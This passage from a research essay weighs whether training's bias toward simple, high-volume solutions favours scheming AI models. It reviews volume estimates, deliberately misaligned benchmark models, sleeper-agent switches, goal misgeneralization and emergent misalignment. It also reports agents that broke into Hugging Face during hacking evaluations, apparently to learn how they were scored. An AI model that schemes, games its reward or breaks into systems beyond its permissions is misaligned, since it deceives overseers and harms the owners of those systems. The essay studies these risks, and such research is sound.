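D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse the second network is at predicting the anchor's outputs than the anchor itself. E_x is the average over a sample of inputs x. The anchor's neighbourhood is the set of weight settings reachable from it in a straight line before C reaches a chosen cutoff. Local volume is the size of this neighbourhood. Scherlis and Belrose usually weight it by the initialization distribution, which makes it the probability that a random initialization lands in the neighbourhood. Unweighted volume can be infinite because some weights, such as those attached to a pixel that is always blank, never affect the output.

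To estimate the volume, they pick a random direction u and search for the distance r(u) at which the cutoff is reached. For a network with n weights, the ordinary volume is

vol = (A_n / n) · E[r(u)^n]

where A_n is the surface area of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. Under the initialization distribution, an integral along each direction replaces r(u)^n/n.

Raising lengths to the power n makes the volume hard to estimate from random directions. With 31 million weights, a direction that is 1 per cent longer than another contributes about 10^134,000 times as much to the average. The longest directions therefore determine the volume, but random sampling almost never finds them. Suppose a neighbourhood is an ellipsoid in a million dimensions, with half its axes of length 1 and half of length 10. In a typical random direction, the edge is about 1.4 from the centre, while a sphere with the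 same volume would have a radius of about 3.2. Because these lengths are raised to the millionth power, the estimate is too small by some 350,000 orders of magnitude.

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling long directions more often and then correcting for the oversampling. They find these directions using the Adam optimizer's existing records of how steeply the loss changes with each weight. An estimate has at most a 10^(−m) chance of being too large by m orders of magnitude, so the larger of two estimates is almost certainly the better one. They can therefore compare versions of the method without knowing the true volume.

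They applied the method to a network of 4,810 weights that reads digits, an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, and Pythia 31M, a small language model. For Pythia, they compared outputs on 20 texts totalling 10,926 tokens, with a cutoff of 0.01 nats. The estimated probability of drawing such a network at random was about

1 / 10^(3.6 × 10^8)

The estimated probability corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits of improbability, or 39 bits per weight. That looks high, since computers usually store a weight in 16 or 32 bits. The estimate may be well below the true probability, and training may also have moved many weights to values that initialization rarely produces. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true values.

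### Smaller neighbourhoods for bad solutions

They also tested whether networks that generalize badly have smaller neighbourhoods. They trained one image classifier in the ordinary way and another with the method Goldstein and colleagues had used to make networks fail on new examples. Both did well on the ordinary training data, but the second, "poisoned" classifier did worse on new images.

By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume, with or without the correction for long directions. Scherlis and Belrose show this in plots with a scale marked in millions of orders of magnitude, but they don't report a ratio. For much of training, the poisoned network had the larger volume. This changed only at around 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit. The difference also appeared when they measured volume only on ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved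 alike.

This last result gives hope of detecting a difference that ordinary behaviour does not reveal. But it compares neighbourhoods around particular networks, and a class whose networks have small neighbourhoods could make up for that by containing many more networks.

### Two forms of the volume hypothesis

Scherlis and Belrose distinguish a strong form of the volume hypothesis from a weaker one. In the strong form, training behaves like perfect Bayesian inference, so the probability of ending at particular weights depends only on the prior and the training loss. They think the strong form is probably false for real networks, because gradient descent moves faster along steep directions than along shallow ones.

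Near a minimum of the loss, gradient descent shrinks the distance to the minimum along a direction of curvature h by a factor of e^(−ht) over time t. If h is 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a cloud of starting points that is equally wide in both becomes about 8,000 times narrower along the more curved direction after one unit of time. Bayesian inference on the same loss would make it only two or three times narrower. Adding equal noise in every direction would eventually produce the Bayesian result, but the noise in real SGD is stronger along more curved directions.

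The weaker form compares whole regions of parameter space, A and B, that both have low training loss. The odds that training ends in one rather than the other divide into two parts:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = log [μ₀(A) / μ₀(B)] + log [d(A) / d(B)]

Here μ₀ is the probability of a region under the initialization distribution, and d is the average factor by which training has multiplied the density of networks there. Under the strong form, the second term is zero when the two regions have the same training loss. The weaker form requires only that the first term be larger than the second for suitable choices of A and B.

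The results on poisoned networks are consistent with the weaker form but don't test it, because they measure only volume. Even if the weaker form holds for overfitting, it might not hold for goals, where the difference in volume may be far smaller.

### Fifty bits in a billion

Carlsmith's rough argument about goals involved a difference of at most 50 bits. Pythia's estimated improbability is about 24 million times as large. Scherlis and Belrose say that the uncorrected estimates are reliably too small by millions of orders of magnitude, and that their correction reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it. A method with errors of that size can't resolve a difference of tens of bits by estimating two volumes separately and comparing the results.

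Small errors in the effective radius matter because volume grows with the nth power of radius. For a network with 31 million weights, an error of about one part in a million changes the result by 50 bits. The choice of cutoff matters even more. In the Pythia measurements, volume grew roughly as the cutoff to the power n/2, so doubling the cutoff from 0.01 to 0.02 nats would add about 15 million bits.

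The cutoff can also fail to separate an honest model from a schemer that rarely misbehaves. If a model's outputs differ from an honest model's by 10 nats on one token in a million and agree everywhere else, the average difference is 0.00001 nats, a thousandth of the cutoff. Such a schemer could fall inside the honest model's neighbourhood, and its weights would then count towards the honest model's volume. A much smaller cutoff might separate them, but at a cutoff of one millionth of a nat, rounding errors caused the search for the neighbourhood's edge to fail in the image classifiers.

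Differences in volume between similar networks should be easier to measure than absolute volumes. If two networks share an architecture and most of their weights, their neighbourhoods probably have similar shapes, and using the same random directions for both would cancel some of the error. A random walk that moved back and forth between two regions could work even better, since the ratio of the time it spent in each would give the ratio of their volumes. The Wang-Landau counts of Pakman and colleagues work on a similar principle. But this method requires a test of which region the walk is in, and nobody has such a test for goals.

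EleutherAI tried a simpler comparison on POSER, a benchmark that contains models deliberately trained to be misaligned. The researchers expected a model with a hidden strategy to change more when they added noise to its weights, which would mean a smaller local volume. But on average, the misaligned models changed slightly less than the aligned ones, and the measure was "mediocre" at telling them apart in either direction. Adding noise to the models' internal activations instead of their weights did separate the two groups, as it had for the benchmark's creators.

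Local volume was no better for detecting unusual inputs. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, treating inputs with small volumes as suspicious scored 0.38, while the best alternative scored 0.76. EleutherAI had also used volume estimates to study what random networks favour, building on *Neural Redshift*. Its results on inductive biases were negative too, and after the POSER tests the group said it had no current plans to continue this line of work. The tests show that comparing similar networks hasn't yet solved the precision problem in practice. They don't establish that honest and scheming models fill equal volumes, because the estimates were noisy and POSER's developers made its models misaligned on purpose.

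### Starting from pretrained weights

Developers usually train a language model to predict text before they train it to be helpful or to pursue outcomes. The later training, by fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or reinforcement learning, starts from the pretrained weights, so the relevant distribution is centred on those weights. An honest model and a schemer that come from the same pretrained model share most of what makes either improbable, so the 1.2 billion bits largely cancel when the two are compared. The remaining difference depends on how much each has to change from the pretrained model.

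Pretraining could change which goals are most likely, because a concept that random networks almost never represent may be easy to use once a network has learned it. But some of the architecture's bias probably persists when training starts from different weights. Teney and colleagues started gradient descent from a complex function in a network biased towards simplicity, and the result was not a complex function. However, their networks were small and started with nothing like the knowledge in a language model.

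Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, sampled the region around pretrained language models directly. They added small random changes ε to the weights θ and measured how often a model's score s on a task rose by at least m:

δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

They did this for the Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and found that the share of changes that improved performance rose steadily with model size. Changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others. The team then drew up to 5,000 random changes, kept the 50 that scored best on a small set of examples, and answered each new question by a vote among the 50 resulting models. This mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning, although part of the gain came from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

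In a toy experiment on continuing curves, Gan and Isola started from small networks with different weights and searched for nearby networks that continued a straight line well. Around random weights, small changes had almost no effect on what the network computed. Around a network trained on many kinds of curve, different changes produced different kinds of continuation, and some fitted the line. A network trained only on lines had no room left to improve. The kinds of networks nearby depended on the earlier training data, which a prior over random weights leaves out.

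How much of this carries over to language models is now in dispute. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (October 2026) reproduced the gains from random weight changes, then obtained similar gains without changing the weights. They gave every token in the vocabulary a fixed random bonus or penalty, kept the sets that worked best, and combined the resulting models' answers by vote. On a set of mathematics problems, this raised one model's accuracy from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent, compared with 74.7 per cent for random changes to all the weights. With equal numbers of draws, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

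A random bonus for certain tokens can't contain a new mathematical skill, so the gains must come largely from producing varied answers, discarding the worst versions and voting. Dufour and colleagues show that a higher test score is poor evidence of useful structure near pretrained weights, though they don't rule out such structure. The same caution would apply to counting nearby models by how they behave on a test and treating the result as a count of goals.

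Sampling near pretrained weights avoids the precision problem because it counts how often a behaviour occurs instead of subtracting one very large logarithm from another. But with 5,000 samples, researchers would probably miss any behaviour rarer than one in 5,000, so they could measure differences of about 12 bits but not 50. Fine-tuning also moves the weights in directions that reduce error, which random changes seldom do, so a goal that is rare among randomly sampled nearby weights might still be easy for training to reach.

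## Whether the simplicity measured in functions applies to goals

A function in the Boolean experiments is a complete table of answers, and the researchers scored the complexity of the whole table. Arguments about schemers concern only the goals of a model that already knows a great deal. Two language models could know the same chemistry, law and grammar and differ only in what they use that knowledge for. Nearly all the complexity of their tables would then come from the knowledge they share. So even if we knew how strongly training favours simple functions, we would still have to work out what that means for goals.

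### The cost of a concept and the cost of pursuing it

Let W be everything a model knows about the world and g a goal. K(g) is the length of the shortest description of g from scratch, and K(g | W) is the length of the shortest description that can refer to concepts already in W. Carlsmith compares values of K(g | W) when he leaves out the concepts that schemers and honest models share.

He illustrates the difference with a model that keeps its concepts in a numbered list. "Pleasure" takes 23 parameters to represent and is number 15 on the list, while *wabi-sabi* takes 10,000 parameters and is number 125,355. Built from scratch, pleasure takes 9,977 fewer parameters. But if the model already has both concepts, a goal can refer to either one by its number. Writing down 15 takes about 4 bits and 125,355 about 17, so the difference falls to about 13 bits. If each bit halves the probability,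 13 bits give odds of about 8,000 to 1 in favor of pleasure. At one bit per parameter, 9,977 parameters would give odds of about 10^3,003 to 1.

The numbers are invented, and the list assumes that concepts that are simple to store are also simple to find. Carlsmith sees no clear reason for this. He thinks the best simplicity argument for scheming drops the assumption and depends only on how easily a model can turn each concept into a goal. Nobody has measured this in a real network.

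For ideal description length, the two costs add up almost exactly:

K(W and g together) ≈ K(W) + K(g | W)

If an honest model and a schemer have the same knowledge, K(W) cancels, and they differ only in K(g | W). In principle, then, a bias towards simple functions would also favour goals that take few bits to specify given W. But the bias would have to track description length to within a few bits out of perhaps billions, and the Boolean experiments were nowhere near that precise. Their networks also started from random weights, so they had no W with concepts that a goal could point to.

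### Does a network contain a goal?

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope reject the idea that a model has a "goal slot" whose contents could change while the rest of the model stayed the same. They call the view that a model's goals explain its behaviour "goal realism". They instead hold a view they call "goal reductionism", in which a network learns many rules of thumb that different situations trigger, and people may describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal.

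They argue that a separate goal slot would be inefficient. Beren Millidge, whom they quote, points out that a system ready to pursue any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current goal and can't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. Training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from reusable parts.

Belrose and Pope also argue that even an explicit objective inside a system may not describe what the system does. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the planner might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, because that fools the classifier. They don't expect the planner to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery, although that would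 also prevent lawsuits.

An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives this view some support. The game-playing system had learned to go right rather than to get the coin. It had two outputs, an "actor" that chose moves and a "critic" that estimated future reward. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable, the critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. The actor walked through the wall and kept going all 114 times it got there. The same training had produced two different substitutes for "get the coin", so it would be hard to say which was the system's goal.

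But the system still missed the coin, and the worry about schemers only requires behaviour of that kind. We can replace "a model that wants paperclips" with "a model that behaves well throughout training and tries to take control when it has a real chance to", which doesn't mention a goal slot. Belrose and Pope accept in a footnote that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour changes in some possible situation. They also list as an open question which learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

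The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where nearly all black dots are flies, evolution couldn't favour one aim over the other. Belrose and Pope reply that the frog has no such precise inner aim, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in situations they are likely to meet. This is a good answer for frogs in a pond, but if someone releases black pellets into the pond, what the frog snaps at matters a great deal, whether or not it has an inner aim. An AI system could face a similar change if it got a chance to take control.

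Langosco and colleagues also define goals through behaviour. They compare how probable a system's path would be if it were seeking some reward with how probable it would be if it were following a fixed rule. In a small grid, their method gave a probability above 99.9 per cent that a policy was goal-seeking when it walked to its target's former location, and about 7 per cent for a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck. The method needs a prior over possible goals and takes too much computation to use in large environments, but it shows that one can reduce goals to behaviour and still say that a system has learned the wrong goal.

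Reductionism weakens the counting argument more. Without a slot in the model that any goal could fill, there is no reason to assume that training could equally well produce a model with each goal on a long list of possible goals.

### Smooth functions and subtle cues

Belrose and Pope also cite evidence that networks are biased toward low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs change. A schemer has to behave well until a subtle cue shows that it could get away with misbehaving, then change its behaviour dramatically. They conclude that the bias makes schemers less likely.

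Whether this follows depends on how one measures change. With seven binary inputs, there are 448 pairs of inputs that differ in one digit. The output of "return the first digit" changes across 64 of those pairs, while the output of "return 1 only if all seven digits are 1" changes across only 7. On average, a function that almost never switches is therefore smoother than one of the simplest rules. It is still less smooth than "always 0", so a preference for smoothness would count against a rare switch, but perhaps only slightly. In the seven-input perceptron, the functions with a single exception have the same total probability as "always 0", so the preference doesn't count against them as a group.

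Whether this simplicity applies to goals also depends on which inputs count as close together. Adding the word "not" to an instruction changes very little of the text but can reverse the correct response. Language models usually handle this well, so any bias they have towards smoothness doesn't stop them from responding very differently to similar texts. Their early layers can turn similar texts into quite different internal states, so a function that is smooth in those states can still change abruptly when the text changes slightly.

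Even an honest model probably needs to recognize tests if it is to be capable. A good programming assistant can delete every file in a disposable test folder, but it should ask before deleting anything on a live server. An honest model that capable would already represent the difference between a test and the real thing, and a schemer would only have to respond to that difference in another way. This argument applies Steven Byrnes's reply about planning to recognizing tests.

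This reply removes most of the added complexity but not all of it, because the network still has to encode the different response. Nobody has measured how much complexity that adds. The models in *Sleeper Agents* show that large networks can contain such a switch, though the researchers deliberately trained it in.

Belrose and Pope make the related argument that deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would be poor at long chains of if-then reasoning. This seems less of an obstacle for models that write out their reasoning, because each written step becomes an input to the next.

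### Colour against shape

Researchers can't yet compare honest and scheming goals directly, but they can train a network on data that fit several rules equally well and see which rule it learns. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, did this with pictures of simple shapes. In the training pictures, colour, shape, size and orientation always varied together, so any one of them was enough to predict which of three labels a picture had. The team then tested the networks on pictures in which these attributes no longer varied together. A network that relied only on colour would get every answer right when colour determined the label, and a third right when another attribute did.

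A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, each trained ten times, all clearly relied most on colour. The convolutional network also picked up some size, shape and orientation, in that order. With colour excluded as a cue, the networks relied on size. In photographs of faces, they relied more on ethnicity than gender, and more on gender than age, though none of these fully explained their answers.

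The team estimated the complexity of each rule from the size of the smallest convolutional network that could learn it with less than 1 per cent training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than the 273,000 parameters of the largest network they tried. This order matches the networks' preferences.

Scimeca and colleagues also argue that the preferred rules fill far more of parameter space, and explain this using the results of Valle Pérez and colleagues. Scimeca's team took networks that each used one attribute, shifted their weights by a random amount and retrained them. Networks that used colour returned to it even after large shifts, while those that used another attribute switched to colour more often as the shifts grew. The team also connected a colour network to an orientation network along a path of weight settings that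 all fit the training data, and found that most of these settings used colour.

Neither test measures volume. Retraining shows where SGD goes from a given starting point, which may reflect SGD's own biases as well as the size of each region, and a path is only one line through a space with a vast number of dimensions. Still, the results are consistent with the volume account, and they are more relevant to goals than the Boolean tables because they compare different rules that fit the same data.

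However, the networks had to learn each attribute from scratch, so the experiment compares K(g) rather than K(g | W). In a large pretrained model that already represents both colour and orientation, the difference of more than 270,000 parameters might shrink to a few bits.

### When more data change the rule

Colour and shape were equally good predictors in that experiment. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, studied what happens when one rule is simpler and another predicts better. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels, which consists of a description of the rule and corrections for its mistakes:

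total cost = L(p) + N · D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule p, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed per example because the rule predicts imperfectly. If a more accurate rule takes ΔL more bits to describe but needs ΔD fewer bits per example, its total, L(p) + N·D(p), is smaller when N is greater than ΔL/ΔD. For example, a rule that takes 2,000 more bits to describe and needs 0.2 fewer bits per example has the smaller total when there are more than 10,000 examples.

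To test this, the team trained networks to say whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. In some versions of the task, the digit's colour gave a simple but unreliable hint. In others, a column of pixels at the edge of the picture contained one of a set of random patterns, which predicted the label well but took a long time to memorize. When colour was the hint, networks relied on it when trained on little data and switched to the digit's shape when trained on more. When the patterns were present, networks relied on the digit at first and switched to the patterns with enough data. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across versions.

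The team estimated L(p) from how quickly the same kind of network learned each feature alone. The correlation therefore shows that separate learning curves can predict the outcome of a competition between rules, but not that description length in some general programming language can. Real networks also shifted gradually from one feature to the other, while the theory predicts a sudden switch.

For an honest model and a schemer that makes no errors in training, ΔD is zero, so the comparison depends only on L(p). Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining lowers L(p) for complex rules because the model has already learned much of what they require, which is again the step from K(g) to K(g | W).

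The patterns at the edge of the picture suggest a different worry: more training could move a model from honesty towards pleasing its raters, even if honesty is simpler. This could happen if the raters sometimes reward a convincing falsehood, because "say what the raters will reward" would then predict the reward better than "be honest". Such a model would be a reward-seeker rather than a schemer. The experiment did not test goals, but it does show that a simplicity bias can protect a good rule from a more complicated bad one, and that more data can remove the protection.

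### The coin, the cheese and the keys

In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues largely corrected the system's goal by placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, and a higher share helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment but varies the coin's position within the last fifth of each level. This was enough for the system to find coins anywhere.

The formula from the compression experiment helps to explain this. Two per cent of 100,000 levels would be 2,000 levels in which going right is a poor way to find the coin. Each of those failures adds to the total penalty, while the description of "get the coin" stays the same length.

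A similar change worked less well in a maze where the target was a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the system learned to go to that corner. The team then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually made the region larger. The system kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, even though this no longer always led to the cheese. So we can't assume that a few varied examples will always be enough.

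In another maze, the system learned to reach a yellow line. When the team gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it again followed colour more often than shape.

Simplicity may not explain all of these cases. In a game with keys and chests, a system was rewarded only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were valuable. When the levels instead had twice as many keys as chests, the system still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than it received rewards. How often something appears in training may matter as much as how simple it is to describe.

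### Narrow training that spreads

The closest experiments on large models concern emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Other researchers got similar results with bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

The training data fit at least two rules, "give harmful advice about money, and otherwise be helpful" and "give harmful advice". The second is shorter because it has no condition. Training often produces something closer to this general rule, which is informative because the model starts out helpful, so the narrow rule seems to require a smaller change in its behaviour.

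*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the narrow and general solutions and found the general one much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice. They varied how the size of the training steps changed during training, hoping that some runs would fit the advice equally well but behave better elsewhere, and found none that were meaningfully better. The apparent differences shrank as they tested the models on more questions, as noise would. In most cases, the models became more broadly misaligned as they fit the narrow data better.

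This is weak evidence that narrow solutions are rare, because changing the step sizes is a limited way to search for them. Zhang and colleagues say their runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions that all spread.

There is better evidence that the general change is easy to make because the model already has the concepts for it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's activations before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing these directions during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to the original model made it give misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time, without any harmful training. This fits Carlsmith's point that a concept may be easy to use once a model has it.

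The apparent reason for an answer also affects what a model learns from it. In the original work on emergent misalignment, most of the broad misalignment disappeared when the researchers presented the same insecure training code as material for a security course. The model learned to write the same code in both cases, so counting functions on the coding examples alone would not reveal the difference.

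However, the "general" solution may not be very general. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared 12 combinations of model and training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test questions was from the training data in the model's internal activations. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Rewriting the training data in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5 per cent even though the content stayed the same.

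They also found no single direction for misalignment. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. These results don't fit well with a model that has adopted one simple harmful goal. The change seems instead to be smooth and to spread to questions that the model represents with similar activations. That supports Belrose and Pope's view that networks generalize smoothly, but it also shows that smoothness shouldn't be measured in the raw text.

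Other researchers doubt that simplicity has much to do with emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training. On that account, misalignment doesn't require a new goal. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the researchers matched the lengths, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

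The measurements are also rough. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested 8 models and 13 sets of training data in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently. They warn that the usual rates depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. What looks like one general solution when measured by a single score might therefore be several different ones.

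These experiments suggest that the easiest change to a pretrained model depends heavily on the concepts the model already has and on how the new data relate to them. None of the experiments produced schemers by accident. The training data openly rewarded harmful answers, and the models then gave harmful answers without concealment.

### Would simplicity choose hydrogen?

If training selected very strongly for simple goals, it would be surprising for a model's goals to depend on its training data. The model in Carlsmith's example could then train on gold coins and end up wanting hydrogen. Most stories about schemers instead involve goals that come from the training task, such as "get gold stuff over all time".

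The systems in the experiments learned to go right, go to a corner, collect keys or give harmful advice, and all of these goals had a clear connection to training. Carlsmith similarly observes that people's goals have an intelligible relation to reproduction. But no system in these games could have learned to want hydrogen and still done well, because it would have had no reason to finish a level unless it understood that it was in training and that finishing would help it later. So the experiments are evidence against goals unrelated to training only for systems that don't scheme.

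A proponent of the simplicity argument could reply that training makes some concepts simpler to use as goals. Carlsmith notes that people find "threat" a simpler concept than "hydrogen", probably because threats mattered more to our ancestors. This would explain why goals stay close to training, but it would also favour the intended goal.

Very strong selection for simplicity causes another problem for the argument. A schemer behaves well in training partly to keep SGD from changing its goal. If SGD will keep simplifying the goal whatever the model does, behaving well won't protect the goal, and the model has less reason to scheme. Hubinger suggested to Carlsmith that the model might still cooperate because it could turn out to be the model that SGD selects. Carlsmith doesn't see why a model would believe this if it could tell that its goal wasn't the simplest available.

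In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and judged that August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, and less to steal the answers.

An interest in scoring is much more closely related to training than an interest in hydrogen. The incident shows that capable agents can go to great lengths for something connected with how people evaluate them. It doesn't show how often this happens, and the hundreds of agents that took part aren't independent cases, because they exchanged messages. It also doesn't show whether the agents cared about scoring well as an end in itself. A schemer would also want to understand the scoring, because it needs to do well until it gets a chance to pursue something else. To tell these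 motives apart, researchers would have to see what the agents did when they believed nobody was scoring them.
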